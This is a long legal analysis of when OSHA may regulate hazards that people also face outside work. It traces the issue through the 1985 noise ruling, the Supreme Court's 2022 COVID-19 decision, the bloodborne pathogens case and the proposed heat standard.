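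The court also answered the objection to the 10-decibel trigger by citing OSHA's finding that continued noise poses a greater risk to workers who have already lost some hearing than to other workers. A hunter with damaged hearing who works at a forge therefore needs earplugs there more than a coworker with healthy hearing does. The employer has to protect the hunter from the forge's noise but has no duty to address noise exposure from hunting.

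Employers did have one duty that touched employees' free time, which was to tell them to avoid loud noise for 14 hours before the baseline test. The association objected that this made employers responsible for conditions outside work, but the court found the requirement a reasonable way to keep the baseline accurate.

The court then examined the evidence of risk. Three bodies had estimated the share of workers who would suffer material impairment over a 40-year working life: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the EPA, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which is OSHA's research arm.

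| Average noise at work | EPA | NIOSH | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 decibels | 5% | 3% | no figure given |
| 85 decibels | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| 90 decibels | 22% | 29% | 21% |

About 2.2 million production workers were exposed to average noise levels between 85 and 90 decibels, and OSHA expected 10 to 15 percent of them to suffer material hearing impairment. That risk is at least a hundred times the one-in-a-thousand level that OSHA generally treats as clearly significant, although that benchmark is for death or serious illness. OSHA estimated that there would be 212,000 fewer cases of impaired hearing ten years after the rule took effect, and 898,000 fewer after seventy years. It estimated that the rule would cost $210 million a year, or about $41 for each employee.

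These estimates also help with the panel's worry about causes. People in loud factories probably hunt and listen to music about as often as people in quieter ones, so if impairment rises steeply with noise at work, as it does in the table, work is probably causing much of it. OSHA could show this for a large group even though a doctor might not be able to show it for any one employee.

A forging company in Illinois, represented by the association's lawyer, later tried a version of the same argument, saying that hearing loss was a personal infirmity and not a hazard. In *Secretary of Labor v. DeKalb Forge Company* (March 1987), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency that decides disputes over OSHA citations, found this irrelevant because none of the cited duties depended on hearing loss alone. Most depended on noise, and six of the company's employees had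 average exposures between about 100 and 107 decibels. The Commission said the argument would have mattered if OSHA had cited the company for breaking duties that only a hearing loss could trigger, but it did not say whether the argument would then have succeeded.

### Shared injuries and shared exposures

The panel and the full court disagreed about which overlap between work and private life matters legally. The panel thought the rule failed because causes outside work can produce the same injury. The full court asked whether people encounter the same hazard at about the same level outside work, and found that they did not ordinarily encounter the noise in these workplaces elsewhere.

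The full court was right to focus on exposure rather than injury. Nearly every occupational injury also occurs outside work: people break their legs at home, and some develop leukemia without ever working with benzene. If that removed OSHA's authority, the agency would have little left to regulate. Exposure that also occurs outside work is a much better reason to doubt that a hazard is occupational, because the job may add nothing to the danger.

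Noise is an imperfect example because everyone is exposed to some of it. The difference between exposure at work and elsewhere is the dose. Under OSHA's formula, one hour at 100 decibels counts as much as eight hours at 85, so somebody at a very loud concert could match a factory worker's daily dose in an evening. Sprouse's remark about eight hours of noise outside work leaves this out. But a factory worker's job can bring that dose every working day for forty years, and hardly anyone goes to loud concerts that often.

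The distinction applies fairly directly to AI. If scheduling software in a warehouse sets a pace that injures workers' backs, OSHA could address the pace even though people also hurt their backs gardening, because gardeners share the injury but not the exposure. But in an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, most office workers would share the exposure with everyone else, and OSHA could draw little support from the noise ruling.

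### Does the ruling survive the COVID-19 decision?

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule because it considered COVID-19 a "universal risk", not an occupational hazard, in most workplaces. The Court said OSHA could still act where the virus posed a "special danger because of the particular features of an employee's job or workplace". The dissenters cited OSHA's noise rule, but the majority did not discuss noise.

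The 1985 result almost certainly survives the Supreme Court's decision. The Supreme Court objected to regulating an exposure that workers share with the public, whereas a forge is loud because of the work done there. The noise rule applied only where measurements reached the action level. Employees can also take out their earplugs at the end of a shift, but the Supreme Court stressed that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". The two courts' remarks about air pollution are compatible too. The Supreme Court listed it among the dangers of daily life, and Sprouse treated it as an outside irritant that did not stop OSHA from regulating fumes at work.

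A company challenging the noise rule today might also cite the Supreme Court's statement that the danger in the workplaces OSHA could regulate differs from the everyday risk of COVID-19 "in both degree and kind". Factory noise is louder and lasts longer than most other noise, but arguably it is the same kind of thing. The Court's own example suggests that this argument would fail, because the Court said OSHA could regulate the risk of infection in particularly crowded or cramped workplaces, where the virus is the same but people are more likely to catch it. A large difference in degree seems to be enough if the workplace creates it.

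Broader readings of the noise ruling are harder to defend. The Sixth Circuit's *DTN Staffing, Inc. v. OSHA* (2021), which briefly revived the COVID-19 rule, cited the 1985 decision as support for regulating hazards that exist throughout society but "are at heightened risk in the workplace". That describes the decision fairly and fits what the Supreme Court said a few weeks later. But the Sixth Circuit also concluded that OSHA could act against any infectious disease that posed a significant risk at work, "without regard to" exposure elsewhere. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, OSHA has had to compare the risk at work with the risk elsewhere, as Sprouse did when he contrasted a noisy shift with life outside work.

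The reasoning in *Frank Diehl Farms* may have become narrower too. Office workers have to be in the office, much as some farmworkers have to sleep in a bunkhouse, yet the Supreme Court did not think this made COVID-19 an occupational hazard. Requiring workers to face a danger at work probably doesn't make it an occupational hazard if the danger is the same everywhere. Compulsory bunkhouses should still be covered, since the employer chooses the building and its condition is specific to that job.

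In 1984, Sprouse complained that the panel did not defer enough to OSHA's conclusion that the hearing loss was employment-related, but his position is now partly out of date. After *Loper Bright*, OSHA can expect courts to defer to its findings of fact but not to its reading of what the Act means by an occupational hazard. A comparison of exposure at work and elsewhere is therefore most persuasive when it rests on measurements. OSHA had plenty of measurements for noise, including those from a study of 6,835 workers at car-parts plants in the Midwest, but it is unlikely to have anything similar for a hazard that is only a year or two old.

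## COVID-19: the Supreme Court's line between occupational and universal risk

OSHA could defend its noise rule by pointing out that hardly anyone encounters factory noise outside a factory. It could not make that argument about COVID-19, which people caught at work but also at home, at school and at social gatherings. In November 2021 OSHA nonetheless required large employers to protect their staff from the virus. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), a small-business lobby, challenged the rule, as did many states and companies, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three. The case, usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*, is the Court's main statement on whether OSHA may regulate a danger that everyone faces.

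### The vaccine-or-test rule

OSHA at first hoped employers would follow its COVID-19 guidelines voluntarily. In September 2021, President Biden announced a plan to extend vaccine requirements to about 100 million people, two-thirds of all workers. OSHA published its part of the plan on November 5 as an emergency temporary standard, a rule that takes effect immediately.

The rule applied to employers with at least 100 employees and, by OSHA's count, covered 84.2 million employees. Each employer could either require vaccination or let employees choose between vaccination and weekly testing with a mask at work. The rule exempted people who worked only at home, alone or outdoors, and it allowed religious and medical exceptions. The outdoor exemption was narrow, and OSHA estimated that only 9% of landscapers and groundskeepers would qualify. Employers had to keep unvaccinated employees who did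 not comply out of the workplace, and an employer could be fined up to $136,532 for a willful violation.

The justices disagreed about whether OSHA's rule was a vaccine mandate. The majority called it one, and the dissenters objected that an employer could comply with masks and tests instead. Both had a point. The rule did not force employers to require vaccination, but if an employer chose to require it, employees had no right to the testing option, and the rule overrode conflicting state laws.

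OSHA based its case for acting on evidence of infection at work, which Solicitor General Prelogar summarized for the Supreme Court in *Response in Opposition to the Applications for a Stay*. OSHA had documented clusters and outbreaks in many kinds of workplace and attributed them to features that most workplaces share, such as people spending long periods indoors together. It found that unvaccinated workers were in grave danger because they were much more likely to catch the virus and become seriously ill. It estimated that the rule would save over 6,500 workers' lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalizations in six months.

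That is about one life for every 13,000 workers covered. If deaths had continued at that rate for a 45-year working life, the total would have been about seven per 1,000 workers, several times the one-in-a-thousand level that OSHA generally treats as clearly significant for permanent standards. The pandemic was not going to last that long, but the size of the risk was plainly not OSHA's main legal problem.

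### The lower courts and the limits of a stay

Opponents filed petitions in every regional federal appeals court, and the Fifth Circuit suspended the rule almost immediately. A lottery then assigned all the cases to the Sixth Circuit, where nearly 60 challengers asked the full court to hear the case at the outset. The judges split 8–8, so the request failed and a three-judge panel took the case. In a dissent joined by seven other judges, Chief Judge Sutton argued that such a broad claim of power needed "unmistakable legislative support". The Supreme Court later borrowed two phrases from his dissent.

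The panel revived the rule by two votes to one. Judge Larsen dissented, arguing that OSHA had not shown that the rule was necessary, because it had not tailored the requirements to different workplaces. She also doubted that every unvaccinated worker was in grave danger, since the risk varied with age. Finally, she thought OSHA could not regulate exposure to a virus that was not uniquely a workplace condition.

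The Supreme Court heard argument on January 7, 2022 and six days later granted a stay, an order that suspends a rule while a lower court finishes reviewing it. The Court decided only that the challengers were likely to win their argument that OSHA lacked authority to issue the rule. The majority said in a footnote that it took no position on any other issue, including whether the virus posed a grave danger to employees. In *OSHA and Public Health in an Emergency and a Culture War*, the law professor Carlson (2022) therefore describes the ruling as a prediction rather than a decision on the merits.

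The stay still ended the rule in practice, since an emergency measure meant to last six months is of little use after a long lawsuit. OSHA withdrew it on January 26 and, according to Mondaq, asked the Sixth Circuit to dismiss the remaining challenges as moot. OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing ETS* explains that the agency kept the text as a proposal for a permanent rule but gave priority to a standard for health care. Oregon's workplace safety agency dropped its plans for a matching rule, as NFIB's *Oregon OSHA Abandons Vaccine and Testing Standard* reports. No court issued a final judgment on the federal rule, but justices and lower-court judges have cited the 2022 opinion much as they would any other precedent.

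### The majority's argument

The unsigned majority opinion began with the scale of the rule, which ordered 84 million people to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The majority saw this as an exercise of power of vast economic and political significance, so OSHA had to show that the OSH Act "plainly" authorized it. This is the reasoning of the major questions doctrine, although the majority did not use the name.

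The majority emphasized that Congress told OSHA to write "occupational" standards and to protect employees, and that no provision of the Act deals with public health in general. The government did not dispute that OSHA could regulate only work-related dangers, but it argued that catching COVID-19 at work was one of them.

The majority disagreed. It reasoned that COVID-19 was a risk in many workplaces but not an occupational hazard in most, because it spread wherever people gathered. The majority called this a "universal risk", like crime, air pollution or other communicable diseases. Letting OSHA regulate such dangers "simply because most Americans have jobs" would greatly expand the agency's authority, since people face nearly every danger in life during working hours too.

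The rule itself raised two further concerns, that a vaccination stays with an employee after work, unlike a hard hat or a fire exit, and that OSHA had never issued a comparable rule. OSHA had used its emergency power only nine times before the pandemic. Challengers took six of those rules to court, and only one survived in full. The majority thought it telling that in half a century OSHA had not adopted a broad public health rule against a threat "untethered, in any causal sense, from the workplace".

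That last phrase is hard to defend as a description of the evidence. If a cashier catches the virus from a customer, the job is a cause of the infection in the ordinary sense, and OSHA had collected hundreds of reports of workplace outbreaks, which the majority did not discuss. The majority's point makes more sense if it means that the usual workplace made infection no more likely than the rest of a person's life did. But the majority cited no data for this factual claim.

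The majority said OSHA could still issue "targeted regulations" where the features of a job or workplace made the virus a special danger. Its two examples were researchers who work with the virus and people in particularly crowded or cramped workplaces. Unlike the virus in a research laboratory, which is brought in for study, the virus in a crowded packing plant comes from the surrounding community, and crowding helps it spread. The second example therefore shows that OSHA may regulate a hazard that comes from outside the workplace if conditions at work make it worse.

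Both sides also cited recent actions by Congress. The majority noted that the Senate had voted in December 2021 to disapprove the rule, and the dissenters cited the $100 million that Congress had given OSHA earlier that year for COVID-19 worker protection. Neither point is strong, because a vote by one chamber is not law and the appropriation did not specify which protections OSHA could order.

The majority declined to weigh the lives the rule might save against the billions of dollars it might cost employers. It said this was a job for elected officials.

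### The dissent: a hazard can be at work and elsewhere

In a joint dissent, Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan started from the emergency provision, under which OSHA "shall" act when employees face grave danger from harmful agents or "new hazards". They reasoned that the virus was both, since it was obviously new and dictionaries define a virus as an agent of disease. It had killed over 725,000 Americans by the time OSHA acted. OSHA had also explained in detail why vaccination, or masks with testing, would prevent more deaths than weaker measures. The dissenters thought this easily met the Act's substantial-evidence test.

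The dissenters argued that nothing in this text makes it relevant whether the hazard also exists outside the workplace. They agreed that OSHA was not a general public health regulator and could protect only employees, and only from dangers at work, but they thought the rule stayed within those limits. OSHA already had rules against fire, faulty wiring, blocked exits, unsafe drinking water and excessive noise, all of which also endanger people in homes, schools or stadiums. Many of these rules apply to nearly every workplace.

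The dissenters also argued that even if OSHA had to show that work made the danger worse, it had done so. Workplaces bring many people together for long periods, and employees have little control over whom they meet or how close they stand. OSHA had found outbreaks in shops, restaurants, construction sites and ordinary offices as well as on assembly lines. If they were right, the typical American workplace was one of the "crowded" places where the majority would have let OSHA act.

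The dissenters had the stronger argument on the statutory text. The majority never explained why a new virus is not a "new hazard", and its only reply on fire and sanitation was that vaccination is different. It could have given a stronger reply, that faulty wiring, though common, is a feature of each workplace that the employer can repair, whereas people carry a virus from place to place. But this distinction would not have answered the dissenters' second argument, because ventilation and crowding are also features of a workplace.

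The dissenters read the Act more broadly than the majority. They would have allowed OSHA to address "all hazards present in the workplace" or, more cautiously, "at least, all hazards in part created by conditions there". The first version has the drawback that OSHA could require shops to guard against street crime, or offices against seasonal flu, wherever the danger was grave or significant enough. The second version is close to the majority's test, so under it the two sides mainly disagreed about whether ordinary workplaces raised the risk and who should decide that. On those questions, the majority gave OSHA much less deference than the Act seems to require.

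Even so, Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed* (2022) points out that all nine justices accepted that OSHA has no general license to protect public health, but can address COVID-19 at work in some circumstances. Carlson thinks the majority's contrast between "occupational" and "public" health is a false dichotomy, since OSHA had regulated cancer, hepatitis and HIV where work significantly increased the risk. That criticism fits the majority's rhetoric better than its rule, which would let OSHA regulate COVID-19 under the same condition.

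### Gorsuch's concurrence

Justice Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, that the case was about who decides. States have a general power to protect public health, while a federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it. Congress had passed several major COVID-19 laws, but none gave OSHA the power it claimed.

Gorsuch also pointed out that OSHA had changed its position. In 2020, in a case involving the AFL-CIO, the Labor Department told a federal court that the emergency provision did "not authorize OSHA to issue sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside the workplace. Since *Loper Bright*, such a change would weaken an agency's case even more.

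Gorsuch's account of the statute was selective, though. When he quoted the emergency provision, he left out the words "or from new hazards", which the majority had quoted and which were one of the two phrases the dissenters relied on.

Gorsuch's concurrence went further than the majority. He wrote that if the provision gave OSHA the power it claimed, it would probably be unconstitutional, because OSHA would become a "roving commission" free to look for evils and correct them. An agency that won a broad reading of its statute would then face a nondelegation challenge. Only three justices took this view of the provision, and the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar attack on OSHA's ordinary safety standards in 2023. According to the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit sides with OSHA over power to set workplace safety standards* (2023), Judge Griffin reasoned that a standard must be no stricter and no weaker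 than a workplace risk requires.

### How much worse must the danger be at work?

The majority compared the risk at work with "the everyday risk" that everyone faces, but it did not say how large the difference must be. In *NFIB v. Department of Labor, OSHA in a Few Sentences*, the law professor Duff found the opinion unsophisticated on this point and noted that workers' compensation lawyers call the problem "neutral risk."

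Workers' compensation is the state-run system that pays employees for injuries arising out of their employment. Some risks clearly belong to the job, such as a machine that crushes a hand, and some are personal, such as a heart condition. Risks that are neither are called neutral. The standard examples are lightning and stray bullets, which can strike anyone but sometimes strike people at work. States have used several tests to decide when an employer must pay.

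| Test | When a neutral risk counts as work-related | COVID-19 caught in an ordinary office |
|---|---|---|
| Peculiar risk | The danger is of a kind that people do not face outside the job | No |
| Increased risk | The job exposes the employee to more of the danger than the public faces | Depends on the evidence |
| Actual risk | The job exposes the employee to the danger, however common it is elsewhere | Yes |
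| Positional risk | The injury would not have happened if the job had not put the employee in that place at that time | Yes |

The Supreme Court's decision rules out the last two tests for OSHA standards, because it is not enough that employees face the danger "while on the clock". The increased-risk test fits the decision best. The Court's remark that the danger in special workplaces differs "in both degree and kind" sounds like the peculiar-risk test, but its example of crowded workplaces does not fit that test. The dissenters' broader reading resembles the actual-risk test, though they also tried to satisfy the increased-risk test with their argument about outbreaks.

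Even the increased-risk test leaves open whether courts should compare risk by the hour or by the week. If an hour in an office carries the same chance of infection as an hour in a café, the hourly risk is no higher at work, but an employee who spends forty hours a week in the office still runs a much higher total risk than someone who stays at home. The majority's reference to the clock suggests that it would compare hours. In the noise case, by contrast, the Fourth Circuit counted both how loud the workplace was and how long the noise lasted.

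There is also no minimum ratio of risk at work to risk elsewhere. A risk 10% higher at work might be real but too small to measure reliably, while a tenfold increase would surely be enough. For increases in between, a judge would have to decide whether the danger was still "everyday".

Workers' compensation cannot supply the number. Its judges ask, after an injury, what caused one person's loss, whereas OSHA acts in advance for large groups. OSHA can therefore use statistics to show an increased risk even if nobody can trace a particular infection, which ought to make its task easier where it has good data. Duff concluded that the law would eventually have to work out how to cover "mixed" risks, and he thought the ruling left room for states to adopt rules that OSHA could not.

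### Industries, jobs and tasks

It is also unclear whether OSHA has to compare industries, jobs or workplaces. The majority complained that the rule drew no distinctions "based on industry or risk of exposure", so that lifeguards and linemen faced the same requirements as medics and meatpackers. Elsewhere the majority referred to the features of "an employee's job or workplace". A job's risk can differ from its industry's. For example, a hospital's accountant works in a dangerous industry but may have a safe job, and a supermarket cashier may have a riskier job than most people in retail.

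The Seventh Circuit had dealt with this problem in a case about OSHA's 1991 bloodborne pathogens standard, which protects health care workers from viruses in patients' blood, mainly hepatitis B and HIV. Workers must treat every patient's blood as potentially infected, a practice known as universal precautions. Employers must provide gloves, masks and safe ways of handling needles. They must also offer the hepatitis B vaccine for free, but employees may refuse it.

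Neither virus was mainly a workplace danger. The government estimated that the United States had about 280,000 hepatitis B infections a year, of which 8,700, or about 3%, were in health care workers with occupational exposure. Yet the disease killed around 200 health care workers a year, and OSHA expected the rule to prevent between 113 and 129 of those deaths at an annual cost of $813 million.

Dentists sued, arguing that OSHA had to prove a significant risk in dentistry specifically. Only one of the 24 American health care workers known to have caught HIV from patients was a dental employee. In *American Dental Association v. Martin*, Judge Posner (1993) rejected the argument. He wrote that OSHA could not impose heavy burdens on a safe industry just because it belonged to a riskier sector, but that it did not have to proceed workplace by workplace. OSHA had explained that the risk "goes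 with practices" and not with industries. A dental hygienist can get splashed with blood as easily as many hospital workers can, and the rule required protective clothing only where someone could reasonably expect a splash.

Judge Coffey dissented from this part of the ruling. OSHA had grouped surgery in large city hospitals with one-chair dental practices and private homes, and he thought a sector with 316,000 affected employees deserved its own finding of risk. He compared the rule to killing a fly with a sledgehammer. His complaint resembles the Supreme Court's later objection to the COVID-19 rule, but Posner's approach fits the Court's test better. If the features of a job can create a special danger, it makes sense to regulate the dangerous task wherever people perform it.

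Posner found one flaw in the rule, which was that OSHA had not explained how home health agencies could keep kitchens clean or ensure running water in the houses where their nurses work, since the agencies do not control those houses. The court therefore set aside the rule for work at such sites. It is hard to justify imposing a duty on an employer that has no practical way to control the hazard, even when the danger to the employee is real.

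OSHA could have modeled a COVID-19 rule on the 1991 standard, with duties that depended on crowding, ventilation or time spent close to other people. The rule would then have targeted workplace conditions rather than employer size, which has no obvious connection with infection. But if OSHA had set the threshold for those duties so low that nearly every office met it, a court would probably have considered the rule equivalent to the 2021 one.

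Congress had also specifically ordered OSHA to finish the bloodborne pathogens standard and, as Prelogar noted, later told the agency to strengthen it. Congress gave no such orders for the COVID-19 rule.

### Was it the hazard, the breadth or the vaccine?

The majority objected that the virus was a universal risk, that the rule covered too many people and that vaccination is permanent. It did not say which of these objections would have been enough alone. A rule requiring better ventilation in every office would raise the first two objections, while a vaccine requirement for meatpackers would raise only the third. Carlson reads the opinion as suggesting that OSHA could defend a vaccination rule aimed at a few specific settings.

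A second ruling on the same day helps distinguish the three. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the Department of Health and Human Services to require vaccination for staff at facilities that receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older, disabled and poorer Americans. The rule covered about 10 million health care workers. It was stricter than OSHA's in one respect, because it had no testing option, though it did have medical and religious exemptions. The vote was 5–4. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted against OSHA and for the health department.

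A nurse's vaccination is as permanent as an office clerk's, so permanence alone cannot have been enough to block a vaccination rule. It also did not matter in the health care case that patients could catch the virus anywhere. The statute on hospitals lets the health secretary set conditions he finds necessary for the "health and safety" of people who receive services there, and similar provisions cover most of the other facilities. The majority thought the vaccination rule fitted this language neatly. Hospitals already had to run infection-control programs, and state law already required many health care workers to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles. The word "occupational", which the Court had relied on to block OSHA's rule, did not restrict the health secretary.

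Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the government had pieced together its authority from scattered provisions, some of which did not mention health and safety. He also objected that a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of a shift, the same point that had counted against OSHA.

The two majorities treated novelty differently. In the OSHA case, the majority took the agency's lack of any similar rule as a sign that it had gone too far. The health department had never required vaccination as a condition of funding either, but the majority in its case observed that it had "never had to address an infection problem of this scale and scope". OSHA could have said the same. The health department's longer record of detailed infection control partly justifies the difference, but OSHA had regulated infectious disease at work for thirty years.

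Comparing the two cases cannot show whether breadth or the nature of the hazard decided *NFIB v. OSHA*, because the rules differed in both scale and statutory basis. The best reading is probably that the rule's breadth led the Court to demand clear authorization, and that the word "occupational" did not provide it because the hazard was universal. On that reading, courts would demand less of a narrower rule against a universal risk, but the agency would still have to show how the job increases the danger.

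### What courts have done with the ruling since 2022

The phrase "universal risk" has had little influence so far. No appeals court appears to have used it to strike down another OSHA safety standard, and the closest disputes were decided on other questions. In January 2023, the Sixth Circuit joined the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits in upholding an order against a vaccine mandate for federal contractors. As Morrison Foerster (2023) reports, the court called the scope of the mandate "stunning", but its decision concerned a statute on government purchasing, which does not require a hazard to be occupational.

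The Fifth Circuit's July 2026 decision on recording mental illnesses also involved a different provision of the OSH Act. In September the Labor Department asked the court to reconsider its decision to vacate the rule. The department did not challenge the court's narrow reading of the statute, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. If the department continues to accept such readings, courts will have fewer chances to define the limits of OSHA's authority.

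Oregon offers some support for Duff's view that states could go further. It has workplace rules on heat and wildfire smoke, even though smoke can affect everyone in a city, not only workers. A federal court dismissed a challenge to those rules in December 2022, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Oregon Manufacturers & Commerce v. Oregon Occupational Safety & Health Division* (2022). But the business groups that sued had argued that the rules were too vague, so the court did not have to decide whether smoke was an occupational hazard.

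The ruling's major questions reasoning has been much more influential. Later in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that the EPA's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it force a nationwide shift away from coal. In 2023, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not extend to canceling $430 billion of debt. In both cases the statute's wording could have supported the government's reading, but the Court required clearer authorization from Congress because the consequences were so large.

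Chief Justice Roberts relied on *NFIB v. OSHA* in the 2026 tariff case, in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He repeated its argument that a "lack of historical precedent" combined with a very broad claim of power is a warning sign. He summarized the 2022 decision as a refusal to find a vaccine mandate for 84 million people in a power to ensure safe working conditions, and did not mention universal risk. The justices who now use the case most readily therefore seem to remember it for the size of the rule.

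These rulings have not settled how large a rule must be before the doctrine applies. Roberts's examples ranged from billions of dollars in compliance costs for power plants to trillions in tariff effects. If billions are enough, the doctrine could reach ordinary workplace rules. The bloodborne pathogens standard would also have cost billions within a few years, and nobody in the 1993 case treated it as an extraordinary claim of power. The law firm Venable (2026) lists among the open questions what "vast economic and political significance" means and whether the doctrine requires an explicit statement from Congress or is only one aid to finding the best reading of a statute.

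The second question matters more to OSHA. If judges require Congress to authorize a large rule explicitly, the words "new hazards" will rarely be enough, because Congress in 1970 could not have named a danger that did not yet exist. If the doctrine only helps judges interpret the statute, evidence that work makes a danger worse could still persuade a court that even a very broad rule is occupational.

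## Heat: a rule for a danger that varies by job

Heat kills more people in the United States than any other kind of weather. A heat wave affects a whole city at once, but it is far more dangerous for roofers than for most other residents. In August 2024, two and a half years after the Supreme Court blocked its COVID-19 rule, OSHA proposed a national heat standard that would apply to most of the workplaces it regulates. The Court had left OSHA free to act where a job worsens a danger everyone faces, and heat is probably the clearest example.

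### What the proposal would require

Under OSHA's proposed rule, *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention*, an employer's duties would depend mainly on the heat index, a National Weather Service measure that combines temperature and humidity. The proposal sets two triggers for these duties.

| Heat index | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| 80°F | Provide a quart of cool drinking water per employee per hour and a shaded or cooled break area; use fans, air conditioning or heat shields indoors; allow paid rest breaks when employees need them; ease new and returning employees into the heat |
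| 90°F | Do all of the above; give a paid 15-minute break at least every two hours; have a coworker or supervisor watch for symptoms; remind employees about water, breaks and how to get help |

An employer could replace the heat index with the wet bulb globe temperature, which also reflects sunlight, other radiant heat and moving air. The triggers would then be limits from NIOSH, a federal research institute separate from OSHA. Those limits are lower for heavier work. Every covered employer would need a heat plan and a coordinator with authority to carry it out.

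The proposal exempts work that is not expected to reach the first trigger, exposures of 15 minutes or less in any hour, telework, and indoor spaces and vehicles that air conditioning keeps below 80°F. It also exempts sedentary indoor work and most emergency response, including firefighting.

The rule would cover about 36 million workers, according to *Comments on OSHA's Proposed Heat Rule Due Dec. 30* (2024) from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. OSHA estimated the cost at $7.8 billion a year, which Trucking Dive reports as an average of $3,085 per establishment. OSHA estimated the benefits at nearly $9.2 billion a year, according to BlueGreen Alliance's *Economic Benefits of Workplace Heat Safeguards* (2025). The alliance, which supports the rule, thinks OSHA overestimated the cost and underestimated the benefits, partly because the agency did not count reduced employee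 turnover.

### Why the same weather is more dangerous at work

OSHA's notice accompanying the proposal, *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings*, does not directly address the universal-risk objection in its account of the agency's legal authority. OSHA cites the COVID-19 decision there only for the uncontroversial point that Congress let it set mandatory workplace standards. Readers have to piece together its answer to the objection from the factual background.

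OSHA first observes that the general public may be able to avoid long periods in the heat, while workers often have to stay in it for a whole shift. This difference would not be enough on its own, because many office workers also had to be in the office during the pandemic.

The better argument rests on OSHA's definition of heat stress as the sum of the heat around a person, the heat the body produces, and the heat that clothing traps. A roofer hauling shingles and a neighbor sitting on a porch share only part of the heat around them. The roofer's body also produces more heat from the work, and protective clothing can stop it from cooling down. OSHA also points out that some pay systems reward people for working through the heat. As a total load, heat stress resembles the dose of noise that the Fourth Circuit considered in 1985, because everyone gets some but workers in certain jobs get much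 more.

Indoor heat makes the case stronger because the heat may come mainly from the workplace itself rather than the weather. Ovens, furnaces and hot tar can make a building dangerous even on a mild day. A review of 66 OSHA investigations of heat illness between 2011 and 2016 found that 34 involved outdoor workplaces and 29 involved indoor ones.

The proposal also avoids two of the Supreme Court's other objections to the COVID-19 rule. The water, shade and rest breaks end with the shift, whereas a vaccination cannot be undone. OSHA has also treated heat as a workplace hazard for decades, issuing at least 348 heat citations under the general duty clause between 1986 and 2023 (Inside Climate News, *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers*, 2026). The rule's cost is harder to defend, because a court could regard $7.8 billion a year as a matter of vast economic significance and demand clearer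 authorization from Congress.

OSHA classifies the proposal as a safety standard because heat usually harms people within hours and the cause is often apparent. The strict provision on toxic materials therefore does not apply, and OSHA relies instead on its power to set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The Texas produce growers want a court to strike down that power. Costs might also matter more under this classification, because the 1981 decision that OSHA need not compare costs with benefits concerned a toxic material.

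### How large is the risk?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,042 worker deaths from environmental heat between 1992 and 2022, or 34 a year. Spread across 36 million workers, that is roughly one death for every 24,000 workers over a 45-year working life, far below OSHA's one-in-a-thousand benchmark. The bureau also estimated that 3,389 heat injuries and illnesses a year kept people away from work. That rate, about four per 1,000 workers over 45 years, is above the benchmark, although some of those cases were presumably mild.

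OSHA has good reasons to think the official counts are too low. Workers' compensation claims in California showed three to six times as many heat cases a year as the bureau's survey did. Doctors may also record a heart attack without learning that the patient had spent the day in the sun. An average over 36 million people also understates the risk to the workers in most danger. Employers reported heat deaths most often in construction, landscaping, agriculture, manufacturing, and postal and delivery work.

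A challenger could use that last point to ask why the rule isn't limited to those industries. OSHA's best reply is that the danger depends on the task, not the industry, an argument Judge Posner accepted for bloodborne viruses in 1993. A warehouse worker loading trucks at 95°F needs water and rest as much as a landscaper does.

### One set of triggers for different climates and bodies

OSHA has received more than 47,000 comments on the rulemaking (Heidingsfelder, 2026, *Latest On OSHA's Heat Standard*). Employers complained that the proposal was too prescriptive and didn't account for differences among workplaces, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Heat Safety Rule Still Moving Forward*. Climate is an obvious difference. A heat index of 80°F is ordinary on a summer morning in Houston but can be unusually high for an afternoon in Seattle, and people who regularly work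 in heat adapt to it.

The proposal only partly allows for this. An employer would not have to gradually introduce an employee to the heat if the employee had consistently worked in similar conditions during the previous 14 days, so this duty would no longer apply to much of a Houston crew by midsummer. But the compulsory breaks at 90°F would apply to that crew all summer, however well adapted they were. The objection therefore has some force against the break requirement, at least for employers who use the heat index.

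Heidingsfelder reports that employers also object to the schedule for new workers, which limits them to 20% of a normal shift's heat exposure on their first day, rising to 80% on the fourth. Employers can instead give new workers the 90°F protections whenever the heat index reaches 80°F during their first week. The reason for singling out new workers is fairly strong. Inside Climate News describes a 28-year-old farmworker who died in Florida in 2023, a day after arriving from Mexico. He had collapsed while placing stakes for pepper plants.

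Personal health is a more difficult issue because heat aggravates asthma, diabetes, kidney failure and heart disease, so an employer can argue that a worker's illness, not the job, caused a collapse. The noise ruling suggests that a weak heart, like hearing already damaged by hunting, may make a worker more vulnerable to a workplace hazard without being the source of it. That reasoning supports a rule written in advance for large groups, but it helps less when OSHA has to prove what caused one worker's collapse.

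### A death on a roof in Ohio

OSHA had to do that in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing*. On August 1, 2012, a temporary worker with several existing medical conditions spent his first day with a roofing company pushing old material off a roof into a dumpster. The temperature ranged from 72°F to 82°F while he worked, according to Haynes Boone's *Increased Bar for Establishing Existence of a Heat Hazard*. He collapsed with heat stroke and later died.

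OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause for exposing employees to "excessive heat from working on a commercial roof in the direct sun". It also cited the company for failing to train them about heat. An administrative law judge upheld both citations. Safety News Alert's *Worker dies from heat* reports that the judge found the only shade on the roof came from stacks of roofing material and moved with the sun. The company had no program to get the man used to the heat and had not changed its break schedule for the forecast.

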